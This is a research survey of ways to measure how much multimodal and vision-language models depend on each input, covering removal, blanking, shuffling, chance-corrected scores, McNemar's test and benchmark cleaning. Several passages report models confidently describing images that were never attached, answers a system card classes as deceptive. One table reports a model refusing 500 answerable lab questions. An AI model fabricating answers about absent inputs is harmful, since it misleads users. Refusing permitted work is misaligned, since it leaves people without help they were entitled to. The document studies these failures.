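Test-time removal can also make an input look more necessary than it is. Howard, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Malformer*, built a detector of malicious software that receives each Windows program in four forms: its code as text, a graph of its function calls, and an image and a sound clip made directly from its bytes. It classified 98.3% of programs correctly with all four forms, but only 78.9% without the image and the graph. Separate models trained on text alone and sound alone scored 93.7% and 92.9%, so high accuracy is possible without the image and the graph. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the test set for the single-input models left out programs whose code the researchers could not extract. The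 combined model had evidently learned to use text and sound together with the other two forms, and it did badly without them.

A model retrained without an input may differ from the original in ways unrelated to that input, and if it does badly, a better training method might still have succeeded. A good score is more informative. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, trained models to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that received only the second sentence was right 66.3% of the time, about twice the rate for guessing. The task makes no sense without the first sentence, so the second sentences must contain accidental clues.

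### Omitting the input

The most direct way to remove an input at test time is to omit it. A vision-language model then receives only the text, and its score measures how well it does without the image. This works best with models that have learned to handle missing inputs. In *Meow-Omni 1*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer what a cat intends from video, sound and body-worn sensors. Their training examples contained various combinations of the three, with nothing in place of the missing ones. On 527 questions with four options each, the model scored 71.2% with all inputs, 70.8% without sound, 68.4% without the sensor readings and 55.0% without video. Omitting sound lowered the score by only about two questions.

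*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) withheld the image from six open-weight models, and their accuracy fell by 16 to 45 points, to between roughly 1% and 9%. The study treats this drop as an estimate of the image's contribution. The estimate may be too high, because omitting the image may do more than remove information. A model that expects a picture might decline to answer a question it could have guessed. The result may also depend on whether the researchers tell the model that the image is missing.

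Omitting an image and blanking it can lead to opposite conclusions about how much a model relies on it. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, asked vision-language models to drive a simulated car by choosing one of five actions based on a picture of the road. When they replaced the picture with a plain grey rectangle, a small model called SmolVLM chose the same action as before for 90% of frames. When they left the image out, it did so for only 10%. The first result suggests that SmolVLM hardly uses the image, while the second suggests that it relies on the image almost entirely. They conclude that the presence of an image affects this model far more than the image's content does.

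### Blank images and noise

Replacing an image with a blank one removes its content but still gives the encoder a picture to process. Comparing the model's results on the two images measures how much the content contributed. Noise works the same way, with random pixel values instead of a single colour.

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced every image in its test with noise, and average performance on ordinary questions stayed above 95%. Most of those questions could evidently be answered without the picture, because a strange input can easily confuse a model into giving wrong answers but is unlikely to supply right ones. This makes a high score easier to interpret than a low one. The exception is a model that responds to strange inputs by always giving the same answer, when that answer happens to be a good one. In the driving simulator, for example, a policy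 of always slowing down travelled farther and crashed less than a hand-written controller with exact information about the traffic.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, compared several kinds of removal in seven models. The table shows the accuracy of four of these models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Guessing would score 50%.

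| Model | Full image | No image | Three quarters blacked out | Mixed with 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 50% | 81% | 60% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 50% | 80% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 57% | 80% | 54% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 50% | 76% | 72% |

The methods in the last two columns only partly remove the picture, and they destroy different information. Blacking out leaves a quarter of the picture untouched, while noise obscures all of it. The ranking of the models depends on the method, since LLaVA does worst of the four when most of the picture is black and best when the picture is noisy.

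Lan and colleagues also added "unknown" as a possible answer. With noisy images, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of questions and Gemma for 78%. With blackened images, the figures were 5% and 9%, and with no image, neither model chose it. An evaluator who marked "unknown" as wrong would record a large drop in score under noise, although declining to answer was reasonable. The same evaluator might not notice that both models kept answering yes or no without an image.

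Some researchers compare the model's answers with and without the input and ignore which are correct, but this can also mislead. In the driving experiment, a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, chose to stop for every one of the 144 blank frames, 144 noise frames and 144 prompts without an image. It also chose to stop for 39.6% of the real frames, so its actions for the blank and real frames matched 39.6% of the time. That match rate could be misread as a sign that the model can partly do without the picture.

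### When a blank input acts as a signal

An all-black image still has content, and a model may have learned what such content usually means. Howard and colleagues saw this in their malware detector, whose predictions became heavily skewed when they gave its image encoder a picture made entirely of zeros or entirely of ones. When they instead replaced the encoder's output with zeros, the model could in effect ignore the image, and accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.9%.

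They suspect the cause is how they make the pictures. A program's bytes fill an image of fixed size, three bytes to a pixel, and zeros fill any remaining space, so shorter programs produce pictures with more black. To this encoder, an all-black picture resembles an extremely short program. If harmless and malicious programs in the training data differed in length, the model may have learned to use blackness as evidence of which kind a program was. This explains the zeros better than the ones, since padding never produces ones.

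Zeroing the encoder's output leaves the classifier that reads it with no information from the image. A black picture does not, because the encoder still turns it into a list of numbers as specific as any other. This classifier's training included some zeros because it used dropout, a technique that sets randomly chosen values to zero so that a model does not depend too much on any of them. If a classifier was trained without such zeros, an all-zero input might be as unlike its training data as a black picture is unlike the encoder's.

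Researchers call an input off-distribution if it is unlike those in the model's training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term missingness bias for errors caused by how an experimenter removes something rather than by its absence. They blacked out small squares of photographs and tested ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the results. Its answers drifted towards a few unrelated categories, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. An experimenter who used these changes to score each square's importance would mostly have measured the effect of the black squares.

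Jain and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which processes an image as a list of patches. This let them delete patches without replacing them. The model mostly kept its original answer, or gave a sensible alternative, even when large parts of the image were gone.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. A classifier correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often a model gives each answer for complete inputs and for inputs with parts removed:

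bias = sum over all answers of *q* × ln(*q* / *p*)

Here *p* is the share of complete inputs that get a particular answer, and *q* is the share of reduced inputs that get it. Suppose a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 80% of the reduced ones. The bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same.

This measure works well for removing small parts of the input, when the rest should be enough for a correct answer, but less well for removing a whole modality. A model that has lost its only image might reasonably give the most common answer every time, and the formula would count this as a large bias.

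Sridhar and colleagues compared several remedies. Further training on inputs with random parts missing often greatly reduced the bias, but it changes the model under study. Different fillers, such as the average colour, gave inconsistent results. XGBoost, a method for tabular data, has built-in support for missing values, but on one medical dataset, leaving values missing produced about twice as much bias as filling the gaps with averages.

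Their own remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a simple linear correction to its output scores. It often did as well as retraining or better. However, they fit the correction to bring the answers for reduced inputs closer to the answers for complete ones. If the goal is to measure the difference between those answers, the correction might remove part of the effect along with the bias.

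### Average embeddings

An experimenter can replace an image's embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces for it, with the average over many images, so that the rest of the model receives typical values. Comparing the results before and after the replacement measures what the image contributed beyond an average one. But an average may not resemble any real example. If a sensor reads either −1 or +1, its average could be 0, which it never produces.

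A model's output for the average input can also differ from the average of its outputs. Suppose a model assigns a high risk only to patients with an extreme test result, and a tenth of patients have one. If everyone's result is replaced with the average, which is not extreme, the model assigns nobody a high risk. If each patient instead receives another patient's result, it still assigns a high risk to about a tenth. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) reports a disagreement of this kind. It calculated how much each of six types of data contributed to a prediction, first with average values as the reference point and then with values from a sample of real participants. The two reference points gave different results for the approach that fills in missing data with averages.

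Other fillers are not obviously better. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) describes an attempt to help vision-language models with text-only questions by filling the image's place with zeros, repeated blank spaces, random numbers, or plain black or white images. None consistently improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy, although a component trained for the purpose did.

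### Shuffling inputs between examples

Gat and colleagues avoid artificial fillers by replacing the image for each test question with one chosen at random from the other questions. The comparison then measures how much the model gains from having the right image. Their perceptual score is the drop in accuracy divided by a normalising factor, and it is negative if the model does better with the wrong input. CSS, the model that led its benchmark at the time, answered 83.1% of yes/no questions correctly with the right images and 82.5% with shuffled ones, so it was answering nearly all of them from the words.

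One flaw of shuffling is that some replacements happen to point to the right answer. In *SHAPE*, Hu and colleagues separated these cases, using Twitter posts with a text, a picture and a label of positive, negative or neutral. One of their models lost essentially no accuracy when a post's text was replaced with that of another post with the same label, but lost 97% when the new text came from a post with a different label. Ordinary shuffling, which mixes the two cases, reduced accuracy by 65%, as one would expect if two thirds of the replacements have a different label.

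The 97% also shows that shuffling an input can lower accuracy more than removing it. A model with no text could guess and be right about a third of the time. When this model was given text from a post with a different label, it was right less than 3% of the time, because it predicted the label that fit the text.

The result also depends on what experimenters shuffle. *Merit* (2026) deals with systems that use brain recordings to work out which sound a person is attending to. Shuffling the correct answers, a common check, brings every system down to chance, including one that relies on a quirk of the audio instead of the brain recordings. Shuffling only the brain recordings exposes this shortcut, because a system that doesn't use them keeps its accuracy. When a system also tracks eye movements, shuffling both recordings together shows how much it uses them as a pair but not how much each contributes.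 *Merit* separates their contributions with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over different combinations of the others.

Shuffling and blanking can lead to opposite conclusions. In the driving experiment, the model MiniCPM-V-4.5 chose to stop for every blank frame and slow down for 142 of the 144 real ones, so by the blank test it depends completely on the image. But when de Curtò and colleagues gave it a frame from a different traffic scenario, it chose the same action 98.6% of the time. The model can tell a road from a blank frame, but what is on the road barely affects its action. A frozen camera that keeps sending an old picture would probably make little difference either.

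### Conflicting inputs

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) separates deletion methods, which suppress an input, from contradiction methods, which replace it with something misleading, such as a caption from another picture. Deletion resembles closing a patient's eyes, while contradiction resembles moving the walls with the patient's body. In a contradiction test, the experimenter gives the model inputs that point to different answers and records which input its answer follows.

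Lan and colleagues edited photographs to replace one object with another, then asked six models whether the original object was there. The correct answer was always no, but the models answered yes for 27% to 63% of the pictures. The rest of the scene still suited the original object, which may have led the models to answer yes.

Scoring is harder when the conflict has no correct answer. For *Meow-Omni 1*, Hu and colleagues made 50 cases in which the video and sound indicated one intention and the sensor readings another. They sampled ten answers per case and measured how much they varied using entropy, which is zero if all ten agree. Entropy averaged 1.28 bits for matching inputs and 3.15 bits for conflicting ones, which they take as evidence that the model weighs the conflicting signals against each other.

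The average entropy of 3.15 bits seems too high for a model that wavered between two intentions, which would have an entropy of at most 1 bit. Ten answers that all differ have an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the model typically gave about nine different answers in ten attempts. The mismatch seems to have made its answers inconsistent.

Some changes to an input have a known correct effect, which makes them easier to score. De Curtò and colleagues flipped the road picture so that the lanes changed sides. A model that steers by the picture should then swap left and right. Two models that had passed the other tests and responded to the distance to the next car never made this swap, in 50 cases for one model and 13 for the other.

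### Difference, ratio and chance

Once researchers have accuracies with and without an input, the simplest score is the difference between them. Another is the ratio, which is the accuracy without the input divided by the accuracy with it. Both ignore the fact that a model gets some questions right by guessing. A third score corrects for this by subtracting the chance level first:

corrected ratio = (without − chance) / (with − chance)

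A value of 1 means the model keeps all of its above-chance accuracy, and 0 means its accuracy falls to chance. Suppose two models answer questions with four options each, so chance is 25%.

| Model | With input | Without input | Difference | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The corrected ratio is 35/55 for model A and 5/25 for model B. Both models lose 20 points, but A keeps nearly two thirds of its accuracy above chance and B keeps a fifth. The correction can matter even more on yes/no questions. Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 96% to 50% on POPE without an image. Its uncorrected ratio of 0.52 would suggest that it kept about half of its ability, but its corrected ratio was 0 because guessing also scores about 50%.

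Gat and colleagues scale the difference in two other ways. The first divides it by the accuracy with the input, which gives 0.25 for model A and 0.40 for model B. This is the same as 1 minus the ratio. The second, which they intend for comparing tasks of different difficulty, divides it by the gap between chance and a perfect score. This gives 20/75, or 0.27, for both models.

The chance level can be one divided by the number of options or, as Gat and colleagues define it, the score for always giving the most common answer in the training data. The choice affects how a result is interpreted. In *SHAPE*, a model trained only on the sound from a dataset of video clips scored 71.0%, but always answering "positive" gives the same score.

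The corrected ratio is unreliable for a model that barely beats chance even with the input. If removing the input lowers accuracy from 27% to 26% on a hundred four-option questions, the corrected ratio is 0.5. One more correct answer without the input would make it 1, and one fewer would make it 0.

### Counting the answers that changed

All of these scores start from two accuracies, which leave out what happened to individual questions. Suppose model A's 80% and 60% come from the same 100 questions, as follows:

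| | Right without input | Wrong without input |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with input** | 55 | 25 |
| **Wrong with input** | 5 | 15 |

The net drop is 20, but removing the input changed whether the model was right on 30 questions, including five that it got right only without the input. The model may have changed its answer on more than 30, because it may have switched from one wrong option to another on some of the 15 questions it got wrong both times.

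An answer can also stay the same while the model's preference for it weakens. Lan and colleagues blacked out the object each question was about and compared the probabilities that models gave to "yes" and "no". Most models still answered "yes" for most POPE pictures, but by a smaller margin.

Researchers can use McNemar's test to judge whether a net drop could be luck. The test excludes the 70 questions with the same outcome both times and uses only the 30 that changed. If removing the input had no overall effect, each of those 30 would be equally likely to change in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would then be about 0.0003. For larger samples, a common approximation is to square the difference between the two counts and divide by their sum, which here gives 20²/30 = 13.3. A value above 3.84 corresponds to a probability below 5%.

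Researchers need to keep the result for every question, because the two accuracies alone are not enough to calculate how likely chance would be to produce the change. On a test of 100 questions, accuracy could fall from 80% to 60% because 20 questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, which has a probability of about 0.000002. It could also fall because 40 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, which has a probability of about 0.01.

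A model may be using an input even when McNemar's test gives a high p-value. If removing the input makes 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same and the test detects no difference, although the outcome changed for 30 questions.

Some of the changes seen after removing an input would have happened anyway, because many models vary from run to run. De Curtò and colleagues measure this variation by sending the same image twice. Kimi-K3 chose a different action for 79% of frames when the image was the same and for 77% when it was blank, so the changes with a blank image don't show that the model relied on the image.

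Unreadable replies can also look like an effect. In the same experiment, the software failed to interpret 54 of another model's 144 replies to blank images, compared with 1 of 144 for real images. These failures made the model seem to respond strongly to blank images. In the replies the software could interpret, the model's decisions did not depend on the image.

McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent. De Curtò and colleagues used it to compare a single model with a system that pooled the votes of two models on normal and flipped pictures. The pooled system corrected 35 of the single model's errors and introduced 4 new ones, which gives a p-value of about 0.0000003. But the 272 frames came from only 12 simulated drives, and frames from the same drive tend to resemble each other, so the correct p-value is probably higher. They allowed for this similarity in their margins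 of error by resampling whole drives instead of single frames.

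## What happens when vision-language models lose the image

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, such as what sport someone is playing. Early on, researchers began training a second model, called a text-only or "blindfold" baseline, on the questions alone. If this model scores well, many of the questions must be answerable without the picture.

### Blindfold baselines

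Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answers in VQA, one of the most widely used datasets of the time, could often be guessed from the questions alone. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" would have been right 87% of the time. People had written the questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked about a clock tower only when they could see one. A text-only model scored 48.2%, compared with 60.4% for the best model that also received the pictures.

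Goyal and colleagues dealt with this by adding pictures. For each question, crowd workers looked through 24 similar pictures for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong. On the balanced questions, the best model's accuracy dropped to 54.2% and the text-only model's to 41.4%. Workers couldn't find a suitable picture for 22% of the questions, for instance when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow.

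*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) rearranged the dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and testing. A model that has learned to answer "white" to every question about colour then does badly in testing.

The word "blindfold" comes from *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018), which examined a task where an agent has to move through a simulated house to answer a question. A simple program that never entered the house scored 48.5% by giving each question's most common answer in the training data. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in that data. The best agent scored 53.6% when it started ten steps from the object but 44.3% when it started 50 steps away. Researchers still use such controls. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) gives its blind model the name of the target room as well as the question, so its scores are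 not comparable with those of models that receive only the question.

These baselines were never given images, so they can expose a flaw in a dataset but cannot show how a model trained with images performs without them.

### Confident answers about missing pictures

In *MIRAGE*, Stanford researchers tested models trained with pictures. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams. Each question refers to a picture, but the researchers attached none and did not tell the models it was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer contained any mention that the picture was missing or any expression of uncertainty. The mirage rate, the percentage of answers with neither, averaged over 60% across the tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

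Some of the answers about the missing images were very specific. Gemini-3-Pro counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, and it reported disease more often than a normal result. In that experiment, they told the model in the prompt that one image was attached, so it had some reason to assume there was one.

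A patient taking Romberg's test knows that their eyes are closed, but a model may answer as if it still had an image that has been removed, and someone who reads only the answer cannot tell. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that even when the image is present, the output alone does not reveal whether the model used it, so the paper compares answers with and without the image.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When the Stanford researchers added a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blank and wrong pictures. Telling the model to answer directly raised its mirage rate from 45% to 90%.

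OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives a much lower figure. OpenAI removed the pictures from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and classified 9% of the responses from gpt-5-thinking as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. It had trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. These results do not necessarily conflict with the rates on Phantom-0, because CharXiv covers only charts and the two tests used different prompts and criteria.

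The automated judge may also inflate the rate. Ahmed and colleagues ran the same judging prompt on a smaller model and had people label 420 of the responses. This judge flagged 96% of the responses that people labeled as mirages, but people labeled only 48% of the responses it flagged as mirages. For many of these responses, the tested model had been shown a wrong picture. The judge handles such cases badly because it has no information about what the picture shows. Its error is probably smaller on Phantom-0, where there is no picture.

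### What training rewards

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to discourage mirages. Training lowers a model's loss, which is small when the model gives the right answer a high probability. They compare the lowest average loss that a model could reach from the question alone with the lowest it could reach from the question and picture together. The difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

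Here *A* is the answer, *Q* is the question and *V* is the image. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known.

When a dataset's answers are predictable without the images, learning to use the images does little to reduce a model's loss. In the old VQA dataset, for example, the answer to questions that began "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. That leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty, so even perfect vision could reduce the loss by at most that much per question. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it could reduce the loss by a whole bit, about seven times as much.

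This shows that training allows a model to ignore the picture, but not that it causes a model to do so. The second part of the argument is that training examples normally come with the right picture, so nothing in training determines how the model responds without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap with the kind of picture that usually accompanies such a question. Since people mostly collect pictures that show something noteworthy, this would explain the bias towards disease. Their experiments do not directly test this hypothesis about what happens inside the model.

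The experiments show that different training examples change the behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on questions paired with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong one of the same type (such as another chest X-ray) or an unrelated one, and treated refusal as the correct response to the last three. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the mirage rate for blank and wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrongful refusals of valid pictures rose from about 3% to 15% on average. That model's accuracy on HallusionBench, an outside test of visual dependence, hardly changed (56.2% before and 56.7% after), so it had learned to decline more often without becoming noticeably better at using pictures.

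The same model, trained with only the right pictures and blank ones, stopped producing mirages for blank pictures but still produced them for 92% of the wrong pictures. It seems to have learned to recognise a blank image without learning to check whether a picture suits the question. An evaluator who tested it only with black images would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Another option is to check the picture before releasing an answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured mirage rates of 57% to 75% in 14 models. They reduced the rate to 7.5% with a separate program that compares the picture with the question and withholds the answer if the two do not match.

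### Accuracy without the picture

A mirage can still contain the right answer. *MIRAGE* tested four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures or video. Three benchmarks were medical or biological, and three covered general subjects. The paper's mirage score is the uncorrected ratio described earlier, written as a percentage.

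On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

These scores include credit for lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, for a mirage score of 71%. Correcting for chance lowers that score to 57%, which is still high, and lowers Gemini-3-Pro's from 47% to 25%.

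The researchers also state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added, which requires a mirage score above 50%. But their counts for Gemini-3-Pro give 47% on MicroVQA and 49% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions. The claim seems slightly too strong, though these counts may come from different runs.

Researchers trained a text-only language model on 100,000 practice questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, without giving it the X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

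This is another blindfold baseline, and it shows that the benchmark's questions and answer options contain enough clues for a top score. It does not show that the model is better at radiology than the radiologists, who, unlike the model, had not practised on 100,000 similar questions. It also does not show that the frontier models did not use the X-rays, since a model can use an image even when it could have answered the question without one.

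When the researchers removed the images, told GPT-5.1 that they were missing and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks than when they removed the images without warning. On one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in 5. The researchers suggest that when the model answers as if it had the image, it draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the lower accuracy may have other causes, since the added instruction also asked the model to explain its choice, and a request to guess may lead to less careful reasoning. The experiment covered only one model.

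To find questions that can be answered from the text alone, benchmark designers often tell a model to guess without the picture. If GPT-5.1 is typical, this method misses some of those questions.

### Removing the questions that text gives away

The Stanford researchers propose a way to clean up an existing benchmark, called B-Clean:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images.
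2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's practice questions and on the removed questions, and remove whatever it answers correctly too.
4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

They applied it to three models and three benchmarks without the optional step. It removed about three quarters of the questions from each.

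| Benchmark (questions before and after) | Model | All questions, no image | All questions, with image | Remaining questions, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (1,042 → 240) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 → 514) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
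| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (1,730 → 428) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

Of the methods for testing models on an existing benchmark, B-Clean comes closest to the logic of Romberg's test, in which a patient who seemed steady may fall when they close their eyes. It keeps only the questions that none of the models could answer from the text, so models can rely much less on language to make up for weak vision. On MicroVQA, this lowers GPT-5.1's score from 61.5% to 15.4%.

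But B-Clean also removes many questions by luck. If three models guess independently on five-option questions, the chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. So even if the text contained no clues, B-Clean would remove about half the benchmark. With ten models it would remove 89%.

Lucky guesses cause usable questions to be removed, but they would not explain the drop in GPT-5.1's score. Suppose a model can read the answer from the picture for 50 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 50, getting ten right. It scores 60%. Without pictures it guesses on all 100 and gets about 20 right, 10 from each half. If it repeats its earlier guesses, removing those 20 leaves 80 questions, of which it answers 40 correctly with the picture. Its new score is 50%, the same as the share of questions it can answer by reading the picture. Removing more questions because other models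 guessed them correctly would not change that score on average.

A bigger problem is that the remaining questions may be harder to answer from the picture. We can check this against the published figures if they all come from the same runs. With images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions, including 37 of the 240 that B-Clean kept, so it got about 604 of the 802 removed questions right. Without images, it had got 456 of those 802 right. Even if it got all 456 right again with images, it must also have answered at least about 148 of the other 346 correctly, or 43%, compared with 15% of the questions that B-Clean kept.

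GPT-5.1 could not answer those 346 questions or the remaining 240 without the image. B-Clean removed the 346 because a Gemini model had answered them without the image. With the image, GPT-5.1 was right on at least 43% of the 346 but only 15% of the 240. The same calculation for Gemini-3-Pro gives at least 70% and 23%. So when one model can answer a question without the image, another seems more likely to answer it with the image. An image that shows the expected result may be both easier to guess and easier to recognise. The text might also narrow the choice to two options, so that the model needs the image only to choose between them.

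The fall to 15.4% therefore reflects both weak vision and harder questions. Errors in the answer key would also be overrepresented among the 240 questions, because models are unlikely to agree with a wrong answer with or without the image. Microscopists could resolve much of this uncertainty by answering the same questions. If they did well, they would serve as the healthy control that Romberg's test relies on.

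GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This is possible because B-Clean had already removed every question GPT-5.1 answered correctly without the image. If it ignored the images and always repeated the answers it gave without them, it would score zero. The score is consistent with GPT-5.1 repeating some of its wrong answers and reading other images correctly.

Small changes in ranking also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swap places on two of the benchmarks after cleaning, but they are about 10 questions apart on one and 5 on the other. The Stanford researchers advise using B-Clean only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

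The paired pictures that Goyal and colleagues collected avoid some of these problems. Each question comes with two pictures that have different answers, so no model can use the text alone to tell which answer goes with which picture. Collecting the pairs takes much more work, though, and a second microscope image with a different answer is harder to find than another photograph of a street.

### Journal cases with and without pictures

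In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice cases from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Most cases pair a short patient description with one or more images. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
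| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 86.59% | 82.91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 84.84% | 74.93% |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 84.75% | 82.65% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 69.94% | 68.89% |

Without the images, GPT-5 lost 13 points on the NEJM cases and less than 4 on the JAMA cases. Clinicians who rated the two benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that JAMA cases take a lot of reasoning but are mostly solvable from the text, while NEJM cases depend much more on the images.

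The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Many ask only for the diagnosis and offer five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o fell from 46.3% to 3.4% because it usually declined to answer without the images, and refusals counted as wrong.

Some of the clues came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. Its score with images rose to 90.9%, since the new options were easy to rule out. The original set of options must have helped the model guess, perhaps because the same question was online and in its training data. Reordering the options also lowered its score without images, from 37.7% to 32.0%, though the difference was only ten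 questions.

They also tried replacing one wrong option with "Unknown", which would be a reasonable choice when the image is missing. GPT-5's score rose to 42.9% and three other models also improved, but o3 got worse. A model that dismisses "Unknown" guesses among four options instead of five, which raises its chance of being right from 20% to 25% and could account for most of the gain.

In another test, Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 cases but replaced each image with one that matched a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They take this as a sign that models rely on memorised links between images and answers. But the result is also good evidence that GPT-5 uses the image. If it had repeated its old answers, it could have scored at most 16.7%, because the 83.3% that had been correct were now wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the new images, which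 came from a web search, may have been harder to read.

### Is the benchmark or the model at fault?

Two models can lose about the same amount of accuracy without images for different reasons. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5 dropped 3.7 points and DeepSeek-VL2 dropped 5.6. GPT-5 got 83% of the cases right from the text alone, so its small drop mostly reflects how little the benchmark's images had left to add. DeepSeek-VL2 scored only 38.2% even with the images, so they had plenty of room to help but hardly did. Its small drop more likely reflects the model, although weak medical knowledge could also have kept it from using what the images showed.

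Comparing the model with others on the same questions helps tell these cases apart. If some models gain a lot from the pictures, they act as healthy controls, showing that the pictures contain useful information. A model that gains nothing is then probably failing to use it.

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison by giving 28 recent models 1,116 questions about laboratory results, such as spectra, gels and microscope images. They had already removed or rewritten the questions they found could be answered from the text alone. Every model did worse without the pictures, by 14.5 points on average. The last column of the table gives the percentage of questions asked without the picture for which the model's response noted that the picture was missing and gave no answer.

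| Model | With image | Text only | Pointed out the missing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.5% |

Intern-S1 Pro, a model specialised in science, lost less than one point without the images. Gemini 4 Argon gained more than 23 points from the same images, so the questions are unlikely to explain the small drop.

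Claude Opus 5.5's drop of about 10 points is harder to interpret because it refused 500 of the questions when it had the pictures, and Han and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. It answered 342 of the other 616 correctly, or 56%, which is about the same rate as the best models achieved on the full set. The refusals lowered its score with pictures, so the drop may understate how much the pictures help it.

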